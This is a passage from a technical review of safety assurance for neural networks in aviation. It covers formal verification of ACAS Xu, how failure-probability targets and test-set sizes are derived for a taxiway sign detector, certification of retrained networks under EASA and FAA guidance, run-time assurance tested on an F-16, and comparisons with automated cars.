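New methods still use this benchmark. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) verified three of the ten properties on every network to which they apply. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) calculates upper and lower limits on the probability of an unsafe output. These limits are closer to the numbers in a safety case, but they depend on the assumed distribution of inputs, as simulation results do.

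### From one output to a whole encounter

A network can satisfy such properties and still fail to prevent a collision. For example, it might always advise a turn when an intruder is close ahead, but alternate between left and right every second, so the aircraft hardly changes course. Closed-loop verification covers the whole encounter by combining the network's advice with the motion of the aircraft.

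One method divides the possible states into cells. For each cell, a network verifier finds every advisory the network could give, and the equations of motion show which cells the aircraft could reach next. The computer repeats this until the encounter ends. If no reachable cell contains an NMAC, the system is safe under the assumed motion.

The method can raise false alarms because it rounds outwards to whole cells at each step. Suppose an aircraft is 200 to 250 ft above an intruder and climbing at 20 to 30 ft per second. A second later it is 220 to 280 ft above. If the cells are 50 ft high, the computer must allow for anything from 200 to 300 ft. Smaller cells reduce this error but take longer to check.

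Julian and Kochenderfer used reachability analysis in 2019 to prove closed-loop safety properties for HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS. In 2022, Bak and Tran worked backwards from unsafe states and found that the network compression of an early ACAS Xu prototype was unsafe. These results concern different networks, so they are compatible, but they show that a proof for a research system cannot replace a proof for the system that will fly. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* cites a later comparison of methods for air-to-air collision avoidance, which found no tool that was both complete and able to handle large problems.

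Recent work addresses some limits of these proofs. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) considers controllers that have inexact information about their state. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) makes verification part of designing the controller instead of a later step.

The 2026 competition includes a closed-loop problem for a small quadrotor. Solvers must prove that a chosen quantity, similar to energy, falls at every step from any state in a region. As with the safe-region theorem, a result about one step then extends to all later steps. But a second neural network approximates the quadrotor's motion, so the proof applies to that approximation and not directly to the aircraft.

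### What the proofs assume

| Result | Sensors | Pilot response | Motion | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe regions for ACAS X | Exact | Complies after a set delay | Neither aircraft turns, and the intruder keeps a constant vertical speed | Exact |
| Game version | Exact | Chooses a manoeuvre that works | The intruder manoeuvres within limits | Exact |
| Property of one network output | Errors covered only if the input range includes them | Not included | Not included | Usually exact |
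| Safety Net | Exact, at grid points | Not included | Not included | As on the computer used for the check |

Computers round numbers, so when two advisories have almost equal scores, the network can select one that a proof using exact arithmetic had ruled out. Ladner and colleagues had to change the competition's rules for this reason. A tool's counterexample now disproves another tool's result only if running it on a fixed reference program produces an exact violation of the property. Even then, borderline cases could come out differently on other software.

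A proof can replace a statistical limit with certainty if its assumptions hold. For ACAS Xa on straight tracks, with perfect sensors and standard pilots, Stroeve's simulations put the upper limit on the risk at 60 in a million. A complete proof would lower that limit to zero. But the safe-region theorem does not cover pilots who ignore advice or aircraft that turn, which are the main sources of risk in his simulations.

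This kind of proof also can't provide a risk ratio or a rate of needless alerts, because both depend on how often each type of encounter occurs. Analysts still need an encounter model and simulation to estimate how often aircraft enter the 11 to 12 billion table states in which no advisory passed the safety check, and how often an NMAC follows.

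## How is a safety target set for a neural network?

A network with five inputs is small enough for a solver to check. A network that reads camera images has many thousands of inputs and will misread some images however well it is trained, so its developers have to decide how often it may be wrong. The standards for airborne software don't help with this, because they don't assign software a failure rate.

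### Why ordinary software has no failure rate

Under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, developers write down what the software must do, trace each piece of code to one of those requirements, and test the code against them. The more serious a failure would be, the more rigorous this work must be. *Formal and Practical Elements* (2023) describes how engineers list the functions of an aircraft and its subsystems, then judge how serious the failure of each would be. That judgment sets the function's assurance level, from A if failure would be catastrophic to E if it would not affect safety.

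The same program can have different levels in different uses. In the TUM Institute of Flight System Dynamics' *Machine-Learning for Safety Critical Airborne Applications*, a network that recognises airport signs is level D if it only announces them to a pilot. It is level C if it can also trigger an emergency stop that the pilot can override, and level A or B if it helps an unmanned aircraft move around the airport by itself.

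Hardware also gets a numerical limit on its failure probability, since parts wear out and break unpredictably. Pai (2025) explains in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* that the software standards deliberately avoid such numbers. A programming mistake gives the same wrong result whenever the same conditions recur, and developers can remove it once they find it. Level A therefore requires the most thorough search for mistakes but doesn't specify a failure rate.

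A trained network does not fit this approach. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that its behaviour comes from examples, so nobody can trace one of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, to a written requirement. If developers find an image that the network misreads, there is no faulty line of code to correct. They can retrain the network, but that may change its answers to other images. Some errors will remain when it enters service, and the safety argument has to allow for them.

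Regulators have so far limited the harm such errors could do. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will at first accept learned components only below levels A and B. The FAA worked out an approval method using a level D network from Collins Aerospace that suggests cruising altitudes to the pilot. A 2026 FAA report by Paul, Prince and colleagues covers a runway-alignment system that uses machine learning. They aim to show that the system has a few general properties, such as doing what its designers intended, instead of showing that developers followed a prescribed process.

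### What can a failure probability mean?

A trained network with fixed weights always gives the same answer to the same input, so its failures are random only because its inputs are. Pai therefore defines the failure probability as the probability that an input encountered in service is one the network gets wrong. Suppose a network misreads signs whenever the sun is low behind them, and at no other time. If that happens in 2% of images at one airport and 6% at another, the network's failure probability is 2% at the first and 6% at the second. A safety target for a network therefore has to state the conditions in which it applies.

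### From flight hours to a single image

Pai works through an example that Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues analysed earlier in *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (2024). While the aircraft taxis, a network searches images from a forward-facing camera for "No Entry" signs. The system warns the crew if the network finds one. It can also brake automatically, but Pai leaves that function out.

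The pilots are still supposed to see the signs themselves, so losing the warning is a minor failure. The limit for minor failures is one in 1,000 flight hours. An average flight lasts four hours, so the limit per flight is 4 in 1,000. In the fault tree, signs that the network misses can account for a tenth of this, or 4 in 10,000 flights. An aircraft passes two signs on an average flight, so the limit for each sign is 2 in 10,000. Pai calls this figure a limit per flight, but dividing by the number of signs makes it a limit per sign.

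Standard practice leaves software errors out of a fault tree. Pai includes the network's errors and gives them a probability, as if they were hardware failures. The earlier tree also treated a missing warning as a loss of the warning function. The revised tree corrects this, because a warning can be missing even when every part of the system is working.

The next step is to convert the target for a sign into a target for individual images. At the maximum taxiing speed of 30 knots, the aircraft covers 15.4 metres per second. The network has to find the sign from 85 metres away. The pilot's three-second reaction takes up 46 metres and braking another 20, which leaves 19 metres, or about 1.2 seconds, for detection. The system uses 12 images and confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six of them, so it fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more.

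If the network misses each image with probability m, independently of the others, the probability of missing the sign is

P = Σ (12 choose k) × mᵏ × (1 − m)¹²⁻ᵏ, for k = 7 to 12

Here "12 choose k" is the number of ways to pick which k images the network misses. For k = 7 there are 792 ways, so with m = 0.1 the first term is 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, or 0.000047. The remaining terms bring the total to 0.00005, a quarter of the budget. The total reaches the budget when m is 0.124. The full set of figures is:

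| Quantity | Limit |
|---|---|
| Failure of the warning function | 1 in 1,000 flight hours |
| Failure through signs the network misses | 4 in 10,000 flights |
| Failure to confirm one sign | 2 in 10,000 |
| Detections needed to confirm a sign | 6 of 12 images |
| Highest miss rate per image that meets the budget | 12.4% |
| Miss rate per image that Pai requires | 10% |

The permitted miss rate looks surprisingly high for a safety function, and it depends heavily on the confirmation rule. By the same formula, the network could miss 17.2% of images if the rule required only five detections, but only 8.3% if it required seven. Dmitriev and colleagues had paired a five-detection rule with a miss rate of 19%, using a less exact formula. For that combination, the formula above gives 4 missed signs in 10,000, twice Pai's budget.

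A lower threshold also makes it easier for false detections to trigger a warning. The derivation leaves out this effect because it covers only cases in which a sign is present and assumes that nothing else in view resembles one. Pai acknowledges that the requirements are too optimistic until they also cover false detections.

Another requirement is harder to justify. It limits misses in any set of 12 images to 18.7%, which is the 10% average miss rate plus one standard deviation, so three misses are too many. A network that exactly met the 10% requirement would exceed this limit for about one sign in nine, though the system would still confirm nearly all of those signs.

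### Are twelve images twelve separate chances?

The formula treats errors on different images as independent, and its result depends heavily on this assumption. If errors are independent, a network that misses one image in 50 would miss only about one sign in a billion. But if one sign in a million is so dirty that the network never recognises it, the true miss rate is at least 1,000 times higher.

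Consecutive images are about a tenth of a second apart, and the aircraft moves only 1.5 metres between them, so the network receives almost the same picture each time and is likely to repeat its mistake. Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, describe a car that a laser-based detector had followed for some time, then lost for three steps and found again. The detector probably missed the car because it was far away and its black surface absorbed the laser light. A tracking program that treated misses as independent, at a rate of 5%, would have cut its estimated probability that the car was still there from 99.9% to 11%. A program that modelled misses as persistent would have put the probability at 87.5%. Allowing for persistence improved tracking with all three detectors they tested.

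In a made-up example of the effect on the sign budget, the network misses 5% of images by day and 30% at night. A fifth of signs are seen at night, and errors are independent within each group.

| | Day | Night | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of signs | 80% | 20% | 100% |
| Images missed | 5% | 30% | 10% |
| Signs missed per 10,000 | 0.005 | 386 | 77 |

The network meets the 10% requirement but misses nearly 40 times as many signs as the budget allows. If it missed all 12 images of one sign in ten and none of the others, it would still meet the requirement but miss 500 times as many signs as allowed.

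Pai concedes that the images are not independent, but argues that the formula only sets requirements, which developers must then verify with real, correlated sequences. This is reasonable if developers test the limit for whole signs. But Pai also argues that any network verified against the requirements will meet the safety target, and the examples above show that meeting the limit per image does not guarantee this. The 10% figure is a useful design goal, but the evidence for the safety case has to come from complete approaches to signs.

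*The missing link* (2021), on perception in automated cars, offers a partial remedy. Engineers set a separate limit for each condition, such as rain, and choose a formula for each that links errors in single images to dangerous sequences. Errors caused by rain may be close to independent when only rainy conditions are considered. In the example, applying a 12.4% limit to day and night separately would reject the network. The method still assumes independence within each condition, however, and a single dirty sign at night could cause errors in all 12 images.

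The number of consecutive missed detections can matter more than the total. In driving simulations, *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) found that cars avoided more collisions as the detection rate rose to about 75%, but higher rates brought no further improvement. Even with a low detection rate, a car could avoid a collision if the gaps between detections were short. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) considers a system that loses track of a stopped car after nine consecutive misses and hits it after five more. If errors were independent and occurred at a rate of 10%, the chance of 14 misses in a row would be one in 100 trillion, which is too small to be believable. *Can we reconcile safety objectives with machine learning performances?* (Alecu, Bonnin and colleagues, 2022) also questions whether repeated observations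 can enable learned components to meet safety targets in rail and road transport.

### How much test data does the target need?

The true miss rate is unknown, so developers estimate it from test images. Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an estimate from n independent images is likely to be from the true rate:

P(error > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

The margin between 12.4% and 10% is 2.4 percentage points. Pai allows an error of half that, 0.012, and accepts a one in 1,000 chance of exceeding it. Solving for n gives 26,393 images. The one in 1,000 is the chance of a misleading test result, not a failure rate in service. Pai matches it to the size of the safety target, but the derivation does not require this.

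Hoeffding's inequality gives a conservative sample size because it holds for any miss rate. A normal approximation for rates near 10% needs only about 6,800 images. Both methods require independent images. At 12 images per sign, about 2,200 signs would supply 26,393 images, but if the network treats all the images of a sign alike, matching the information in 26,393 independent images would take that many different signs.

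Testing the limit for whole signs avoids this problem. The system would need about 15,000 independent approaches without a miss to show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 2 signs in 10,000, by the 3/n rule. Repeated visits to the same few signs in the same weather would not count as independent. Testing on this scale is feasible for a minor failure, but a limit 1,000 times stricter would need about 15 million approaches.

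The test conditions must also match those in service. If half of the signs in the day-and-night example were seen at night, the network would miss 17.5% of images instead of 10%, and 193 signs in 10,000 instead of 77. Developers can detect such a mismatch by checking whether the test data are representative, if they know the true mix. Pai adds that the mix may change over time, so a target holds only while conditions stay stable.

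Developers often test a network's resistance to dirty lenses and other disturbances separately from its accuracy on normal images. Pai proposes counting errors on both normal and disturbed images against the 12.4% allowance, with part of it reserved for disturbed images. Without that reserve, errors in good conditions could use up the whole allowance.

### What do generalisation bounds offer?

A network's generalisation error is its average error on new inputs from the conditions it will meet in service. If each answer is either right or wrong, this error is the failure probability defined above. EASA asks developers for generalisation bounds, which are upper limits on how far this error can exceed the error on the training data.

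Hoeffding's inequality gives a usable limit because the developers fix the network before they see how it performs on the test images. The inequality does not hold for the training images, although Pai suggests using it to choose the size of the training set too. Training picks, from a huge number of possible networks, one that does well on those particular images, so a good score may be partly luck. A simple correction is to multiply the right-hand side of the inequality by the number of networks that training could have produced. For a small network with 13,000 weights of 32 bits each, this raises the requirement from 26,393 images to about a billion.

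Researchers have devised tighter bounds, with mixed success. In *MLEAP*, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues tried several on ACAS Xu, transcription of controllers' speech and inspection of aircraft for damage. They obtained precise bounds for moderately sized networks, but inconclusive results for deep ones. They also warn that some measures used in bounds correlate negatively with real performance, so a developer relying on them could choose the worse of two networks.

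Even a tight bound limits only the average error. Galibert and colleagues ask what 95% accuracy means for a system if nobody knows how the errors in the other 5% of cases are distributed. In the day-and-night example, the average error was within its limit, but night-time errors caused nearly all the failures. A bound can support a figure such as the 10% miss rate, but developers still have to analyse where the errors occur.

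Networks that output a number need another definition of failure, because their answers are almost never exactly right. *Safety Process for AI-based Application* (Dalla Corte, 2026) proposes limiting the exceedance rate, the share of outputs whose error is larger than a set tolerance. The thesis, written with the manufacturer Leonardo Helicopters, leaves the conversion to failures per flight hour for future work. The conversion is difficult, again because it depends on how errors cluster. Suppose a network gives one output per second and one output in 10,000 has an error above the tolerance. Isolated errors would occur about every 2.8 hours, whereas runs of 100 would occur about every 280 hours and last 100 seconds each.

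### When the network chooses the manoeuvre

The sign detector doesn't affect which images come next, at least while it only gives warnings, but a collision-avoidance network's advice changes where the aircraft goes and therefore how often each input occurs. A test set recorded while the original table gave the advice may not represent the states the aircraft reaches when the network replaces the table.

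Suppose the network gives wrong advice in one of every 1,000 states that occur when the table is in control. Over a 30-second encounter with one decision per second, that suggests an average of 0.03 errors. But if the first error takes the aircraft into states that were rare in training, where half of the network's advice is wrong, the average rises to about 0.25 errors per encounter, eight times the estimate from the test set.

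The number of wrong decisions is also a poor measure of danger. A "climb" advisory that comes one second late may do no harm, but a single reversal just before the aircraft pass could cause a collision. The network can even differ safely from the table if two advisories are almost equally good. A limit on errors per decision, like the limit on misses per image, therefore has no fixed relation to the risk.

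The target has to apply to the whole encounter instead. In a made-up example, the table has a risk ratio of 0.05 and the safety case requires 0.06 or less. For every 10,000 near mid-air collisions that would happen without a system, the table then leaves or causes 500, and the network may add at most 100 more. Analysts can check this by simulating the same encounters with the table and with the network, as they do when comparing two versions of TCAS. Galibert and colleagues describe a more formal alternative, which combines reachability analysis with a probabilistic model of the encounter to calculate an upper limit on the chance of reaching an unsafe state.

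Either method has to include the network's advice at every step. Retraining can change both which states the aircraft reaches and what the network advises in them, so even a large test set recorded with the previous version cannot show that the retrained network meets the target.

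## Can components that are retrained or keep learning be approved?

A safety case covers one version of a system, but a learned component may go through many. Developers can freeze a network before approval, retrain it on the ground and release an update, or let it keep learning in flight. According to the FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, a frozen network can go through approval as part of the aircraft's design, each retrained version needs its own safety assurance, and learning in flight remains a research topic.

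The FAA calls a component "learned" if it stays fixed in operation and "learning" if it keeps changing. ACAS X, which the roadmap cites as an existing use of machine learning, counts as learned because its table of costs changes only when manufacturers install a new version.

Reinforcement learning does not necessarily mean learning in flight. Developers can run it entirely in a simulator, then freeze the result.

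### What does a change invalidate?

The work that has to be repeated depends on what changed:

| Change | Evidence that no longer holds | What engineers must run again |
|---|---|---|
| The same network moves to a new computer | The match between tested and installed outputs | Output comparisons, timing tests, checks that rounding could affect |
| Traffic changes but the network does not | Encounter model, risk ratio, proportions of the test data | Simulations with new encounters |
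| Developers retrain the network for the same conditions | Every result that came from the old weights | Accuracy tests, proofs, failure searches, simulations of whole encounters |
| Developers retrain it for wider conditions | The same results, plus data coverage and possibly the hazard analysis | All of the above, after collecting new data |
| The network learns in flight | Every result from earlier weights, after each update | No fixed set of tests is enough |

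Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that EASA requires an impact analysis even when only the computer or its software environment changes, because the earlier approval does not carry over automatically.

Some evidence is quick to renew. The 186 standard checks of the ACAS Xu networks would take at most six hours under the verification competition's time limit. The safe-region theorem for ACAS X needs no new proof when the table changes, though comparing the table with the theorem took about eight days on 480 processor cores. But EUROCONTROL's risk simulations for ACAS Xa took about three months on cloud computers. At that speed, nobody could release monthly updates, even if retraining were fast. The FAA acknowledges that the need for assurance limits how often developers can update a network, and wants methods that match the assurance work to the revision.

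Scaling the assurance work to the size of a revision is difficult because retraining can adjust all of a network's weights, so a few new examples may change its output for any input. Suppose the old version leaves 100 near mid-air collisions in a test set and the new one leaves 80. The new version is better overall, but 30 of those 80 collisions may occur in encounters that the old version resolved. Engineers can find such cases by running both versions on the same encounters, or by differential stress testing with the old version as the baseline.

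Repeated retraining also makes a test set less reliable. In the sign-detection example, a single network needed 26,393 test images. If developers try up to 20 versions and stop at the first that passes, one of them may pass by luck. To account for this, they can multiply the right-hand side of Hoeffding's inequality by 20, which raises the requirement to about 36,800 images. This correction works only if the developers learn nothing from each test except whether the network passed. If they study the misread images and train on similar ones, they need a new test set for the next version.

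### Why learning in flight is harder

If 1,000 aircraft each updated their own network once a week, they would produce 52,000 versions a year. Nobody could test them all, so the safety argument would have to cover the learning process. The FAA warns that a system that keeps learning could learn something false or get worse at its task, and says new regulations may be needed, such as active performance monitoring or recurrent certification.

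Collision avoidance is a particularly poor candidate for learning in service. European aircraft receive one resolution advisory in about 2,160 flight hours, so an airliner flying 3,000 hours a year would have one or two a year to learn from. That is also far too few to show whether an update had helped. Networks that learned separately on two aircraft could also come to disagree about which one should climb.

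### The European approach

In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) classifies AI by the role left to people. A Level 0 system automatically gathers and analyzes information, with no link to a decision. A Level 1 system assists a person, a Level 2 system decides or acts under human oversight, and a Level 3 system operates with little or no human intervention in real time. A network that advised an airline pilot would probably be at Level 1, and one that steered a drone with nobody watching would be at Level 3. These levels are separate from the assurance levels A to E, and none of them specifies whether the network may change.

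EASA's development process extends the V-shaped one that aircraft engineers already use. In a V, they work down from the aircraft's requirements to the individual parts, then back up through tests of each part, each system and the whole aircraft. A learned component adds a second V, which makes a W:

1. Engineers write requirements for the component and define its operating conditions.
2. They collect, label and check the data, keeping the training and test sets separate.
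3. They train the network and verify it against the requirements.
4. They convert it to run on the aircraft's computer and check that the conversion has not worsened its performance.
5. They test it as part of the system, then the aircraft.

A retrained network goes back to the second step, or to the first if its operating conditions have changed. If developers move a network to a new computer, they start at the fourth step. Developers also have to record how they produced each version, from the raw data to the installed network. Without that record, nobody could tell which evidence an update affects.

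EASA's March 2024 guidance focuses on supervised learning, in which the network learns from examples with known answers, and on training that ends before the network enters service. Training a network to copy the ACAS Xu table is supervised learning, because the table supplies the answers.

EASA followed with a formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It responds to the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act and sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 and both supervised and unsupervised learning, and that reinforcement learning will come later. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would write the specifications into the rules for each area of aviation. EASA's September paper does not list it among the agency's recent work.

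EASA published the proposed third issue of its guidance on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. In its announcement, EASA (2026) lists reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (systems that reason with explicit rules or facts) and Level 3 as the additions, but not learning in flight. The third issue therefore adds a new way of training a network, but this is no basis for approving one that keeps training after release.

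### The joint industry standard

Regulators in Europe and the United States usually rely on shared industry standards so that manufacturers don't have to prove the same thing twice. The standard for machine learning is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the web page for the European half of the joint committee writing the standard, lists it as a draft with a target publication date of 31 December 2026.

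The committee had earlier aimed for June. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE to the FAA, reports about 1,800 comments from the first ballot. The first issue of the standard will cover only supervised learning that stops before deployment, and only components that the hazard analysis puts at assurance level C or below. The standard will not cover reinforcement learning until a second issue, and EUROCAE does not expect its study of the gaps in that area until June 2027.

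The standard may not settle the matter when it is published. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA is concerned that the standard puts more weight on how developers produce a network than on the finished network. The agency wants direct evidence about the network, including its expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and how completely the data cover the valid inputs. Developers can reuse a well-run training process when they retrain a network, but they have to measure error and sensitivity again for each version.

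### The position in the United States

The FAA expects its existing equipment rules to be adequate for frozen networks. These rules require a system to perform its intended function and designers to limit the effects of failures, but they don't prescribe how to build the system. The agency works out the details for each project in an issue paper. Collins Aerospace documented the design, operating conditions, training data, training process and test results for its network that suggests cruising altitudes. The company and the FAA then agreed how this evidence would satisfy the rules.

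*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (June 2026), an FAA research report, recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI. This recommendation is compatible with the roadmap, which keeps the existing rules but accepts that methods such as tracing software to requirements do not work for learned components. The report also assesses run-time assurance and other ways to limit the harm from a component that nobody can fully verify. It covers work done between September 2021 and September 2024, so it is less current than its date suggests.

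*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) considers a hypothetical system and assumes that its failure would be catastrophic. The paper bases its argument on three properties. Intent means that the specified behaviour is the behaviour people need, correctness means that the product matches the specification, and innocuity means that anything else the product does is acceptably harmless. After retraining, the argument for intent could still hold, but correctness and innocuity would need new evidence. The study is not FAA policy. On 28 September 2026 the agency had no draft aircraft-certification policy open for comment, according to its *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment*.

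### How run-time assurance works

Run-time assurance places a simpler, trusted program between the complex component and the aircraft. F-16 fighters already carry such a system to stop pilots from flying into the ground. It predicts the aircraft's path and, if a collision is coming, rolls the wings level and pulls up.

Suppose a neural network controls an aircraft that must stay above a set altitude, the floor:

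1. The network proposes a command, such as continuing to descend at 100 ft per second.
2. A monitor calculates what would happen if the aircraft followed the command until the next check and the fallback then took over.
3. If the aircraft would stay above the floor, the monitor lets the command through.
4. If not, the fallback takes over now and pulls up at a quarter of the force of gravity.
5. The network regains control once the aircraft is safe by some margin, which prevents rapid switching back and forth.

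The switching condition depends on what the fallback can still achieve. Stopping this descent takes 625 ft. The aircraft loses another 100 ft if the controls take a second to respond, and 100 ft more if the next check is a second away. The fallback therefore has to take over if the aircraft is less than 825 ft above the floor at a check. If it took over at 700 ft above the floor, the aircraft would end up 25 ft below it.

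This design helps with retraining because the argument that the aircraft stays above the floor depends on the monitor and the fallback, which retraining does not change. Jeannin and colleagues similarly suggested replacing any ACAS X advisory that fails their safe-region check with one that passes.

### The F-16 flight tests

An abrupt switch to a fallback can disrupt a flight, so Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, blend the two commands. Their system, Guardrails, uses a control barrier function, a number that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. To calculate it, the computer simulates the fallback from the aircraft's present state and finds the smallest margin to any limit along the way. It also checks that the fallback would finish in a safe condition. If h is the resulting margin, the command sent to the aircraft is

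(1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × fallback command, where λ = e^(−βh)

The constant β sets how sharply control shifts near the boundary. If the margin is zero or negative, λ is 1 and the fallback has full control. Suppose λ is 0.9, the pilot commands a roll towards the boundary at 20 degrees per second, and the fallback commands a roll away at 10. The aircraft then rolls away at 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20, or 7 degrees per second.

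The team tested Guardrails between 9 and 20 September 2024 on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16, with the US Air Force Test Pilot School. A human pilot took the place of the untrusted component and deliberately tried to break the limits. The fallback was a level 180-degree turn. The five flights included 14 test points, on combinations of limits such as these:

| Limits | What the pilot did | Result |
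|---|---|---|
| Load between 0.2 and 4 g | Pulled hard, requesting far more than 4 g | Commands stayed within the limits, but the measured load exceeded them by fractions of a g |
| Altitude between 18,700 and 22,700 ft | Pushed against the ceiling, then the floor | The aircraft stayed between them, with a mild up-and-down oscillation near the limits |
| A boundary on the map | Flew straight at it, then tried to roll towards it | The aircraft turned parallel to the boundary and did not cross it |
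| Boundary and floor | Approached both in a shallow dive | The aircraft banked to about 60 degrees and pulled up, and the pilot later took over |
| Boundary, floor and load | Made repeated attempts, in one case over ten minutes | The aircraft crossed neither the boundary nor the floor, but slightly exceeded the load limit |

Singletary and colleagues report success on every test point, which is accurate for the boundary and the altitudes. The load limit was less strict in practice because the team restricted the commanded load and the aircraft overshot its commands. A more detailed model or an extra margin would address this. The guardrails also intervened relatively far from the floor, taking control from the pilot earlier than necessary.

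The guarantee applies to a simplified model that treats the aircraft as a single point and ignores wind. Singletary and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that safety can carry over from simple models to real machines. The overshoots show how much this depends on allowing for the difference between the model and the real aircraft. Fourteen successes are also too few to establish a low failure rate, because the true rate could be as high as 19% even if the test points were independent.

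Combined limits leave less room for such errors. In one test the aircraft banked to 75 degrees. Holding altitude in a steady turn at that angle takes 1/cos 75°, or about 3.9 g, nearly all of the 4 g allowed. At 76 degrees it would take 4.1 g, so the aircraft could not hold altitude without exceeding the load limit.

No neural network flew the aircraft in these tests. Avoiding other aircraft is left to future work and would need an evasive manoeuvre as the fallback. The theorem also requires the command to vary continuously with the aircraft's state, so it can apply to a network that sets a roll rate but not to one that picks between "climb" and "descend".

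### Does the monitor need its own safety case?

A retrained network's reliability still matters when a monitor can override it, because the monitor can fail to act or act when it should not. The risk that the monitor fails to act limits how much the network may deteriorate. Suppose a network gives a dangerous command once in 10,000 flight hours and the monitor misses one such command in 1,000. A dangerous command then gets through once in 10 million hours. If retraining makes dangerous commands ten times as common, one gets through every million hours, even though the monitor has not changed. Developers therefore still have to measure how often each new version triggers the monitor. In service, a rising number of interventions would be a useful warning that the network or its surroundings had changed.

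The multiplication also assumes that the network and the monitor fail independently. If both use an altimeter that reads 500 ft too high, the network may fly the aircraft too low and the monitor will not intervene.

Needless interventions can be just as important. Suppose one in ten of those dangerous commands would cause an accident, so that a monitor that catches them all prevents one accident in 100,000 hours. If it also intervenes needlessly once every 100 hours, it does so 1,000 times over the same period, and it does more harm than good if more than one in 1,000 of those interventions causes an accident. TCAS studies make the same distinction between unresolved and induced risk, and simulation can measure both risks for a monitor in the same way. For instance, a monitor enforcing an altitude ceiling could block a climb that a collision-avoidance system had just advised, unless designers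 had decided which takes priority.

Letting the pilot override the monitor reduces the harm from needless interventions but removes the protection when the pilot is wrong. At Level 3 there may be nobody to override it.

The objection is a reason to assess the monitor thoroughly, but it is not a reason to reject the approach. The model inside Guardrails has eight state variables and equations that engineers can inspect, whereas even a small ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 weights. The monitor also stays the same when the network changes, so one assessment can cover many versions of the network.

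A monitor works only where a simple program can recognise danger from measurements that engineers already trust, such as altitude and position. To catch a "No Entry" sign that the sign-detection network missed, a monitor would have to find the sign in the camera image itself, which is the problem the network was built to solve. A second sensor or a map of the airport's signs could provide a check. Without one, each retrained version needs its own tests to show that it finds the signs.

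## Do the same methods work for cars, ships and other systems?

Engineers can run random simulations and failure searches on anything they can simulate. Collision avoidance between airliners, however, has four features that make the results easier to interpret, and other systems rarely share them:

| | Airliners | Automated cars | Ships | Flight management software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variables | Five for the vertical logic | Dozens, plus camera images | About 20 for the moves of two other ships | 48 in one study |
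| Model of what happens | Shared, built from radar tracks | Differs between developers | Testers' own assumptions | Expert estimates and weather data |
| Design | One prescribed logic | Differs between manufacturers | Differs between suppliers | Differs between suppliers |
| Failure event | Near mid-air collision | Collision that a competent driver would have avoided | Collision, as the testers define it | Mismatch in a calculated distance |

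On a road, the number of variables grows quickly with the number of nearby road users. Each has a position in two dimensions, a speed and a heading, so ten of them add 40 variables. Dividing each variable into ten bins gives 10⁴⁰ combinations, compared with ten million for seven variables.

One set of ACAS Xa simulations applies to every manufacturer's equipment because the logic is prescribed. Carmakers design their own driving systems, so each has to produce its own evidence.

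Aviation also has the advantage that TCAS is only a backup to planning and air traffic control, so it is useful in Europe even though it leaves about a fifth of the collision risk. An automated driving system, however, performs the whole driving task. If it hypothetically met one potentially fatal situation per mile, it could fail in only one of every 100 million to limit deaths to one per 100 million miles.

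### How many miles would show that a car is safe?

By 2016, a simple calculation had become a standard argument against relying on road driving alone, without simulation, to show that cars are safe. US roads have roughly one death per 100 million miles driven. By the 3/n rule, a fleet would have to drive 300 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour cover about 22 million miles a year, so they would need almost 14 years.

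Showing that the cars are better than human drivers takes much longer. Suppose their true rate is 20% lower, at 0.8 deaths per 100 million miles. After n hundred million miles, the standard error of the measured rate is √(0.8/n). The difference of 0.2 equals two standard errors when n is 80, or 8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet about 365 years to drive.

A larger fleet shortens these times in proportion. Ten thousand cars driving at the same rate would cover 300 million miles in about 50 days, so the argument is weaker for a large commercial fleet than for the small test fleets of 2016. But the public bears the risk while the evidence accumulates. If the cars were as safe as human drivers, about three people would die over those 300 million miles. Strictly, the count starts again whenever developers change the software.

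Developers can get results sooner by counting less serious crashes. If human drivers have a certain type of crash once per million miles, 3 million miles without one is enough to show that automated cars do no worse. Aviation analysts make the same substitution when they count near mid-air collisions, and it has the same weakness. The result carries over to deaths only if the same share of crashes is fatal with automated and human drivers. A car that avoided most parking bumps but often failed to detect pedestrians at night would look safer than it was.

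Even so, road data can provide more of the safety evidence for cars than flight data can for TCAS. At 25 miles per hour, driving 100 million miles takes 4 million hours. Deaths on the road are therefore about 160 times as frequent per hour of operation as mid-air collisions involving a jet transport.

### What the new rules for automated cars require

In June 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle standards approved the first global rules for fully automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) sets out what manufacturers must do:

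- operate an audited safety management system that covers the driving system's whole life
- show that their test environments, including simulators, are credible
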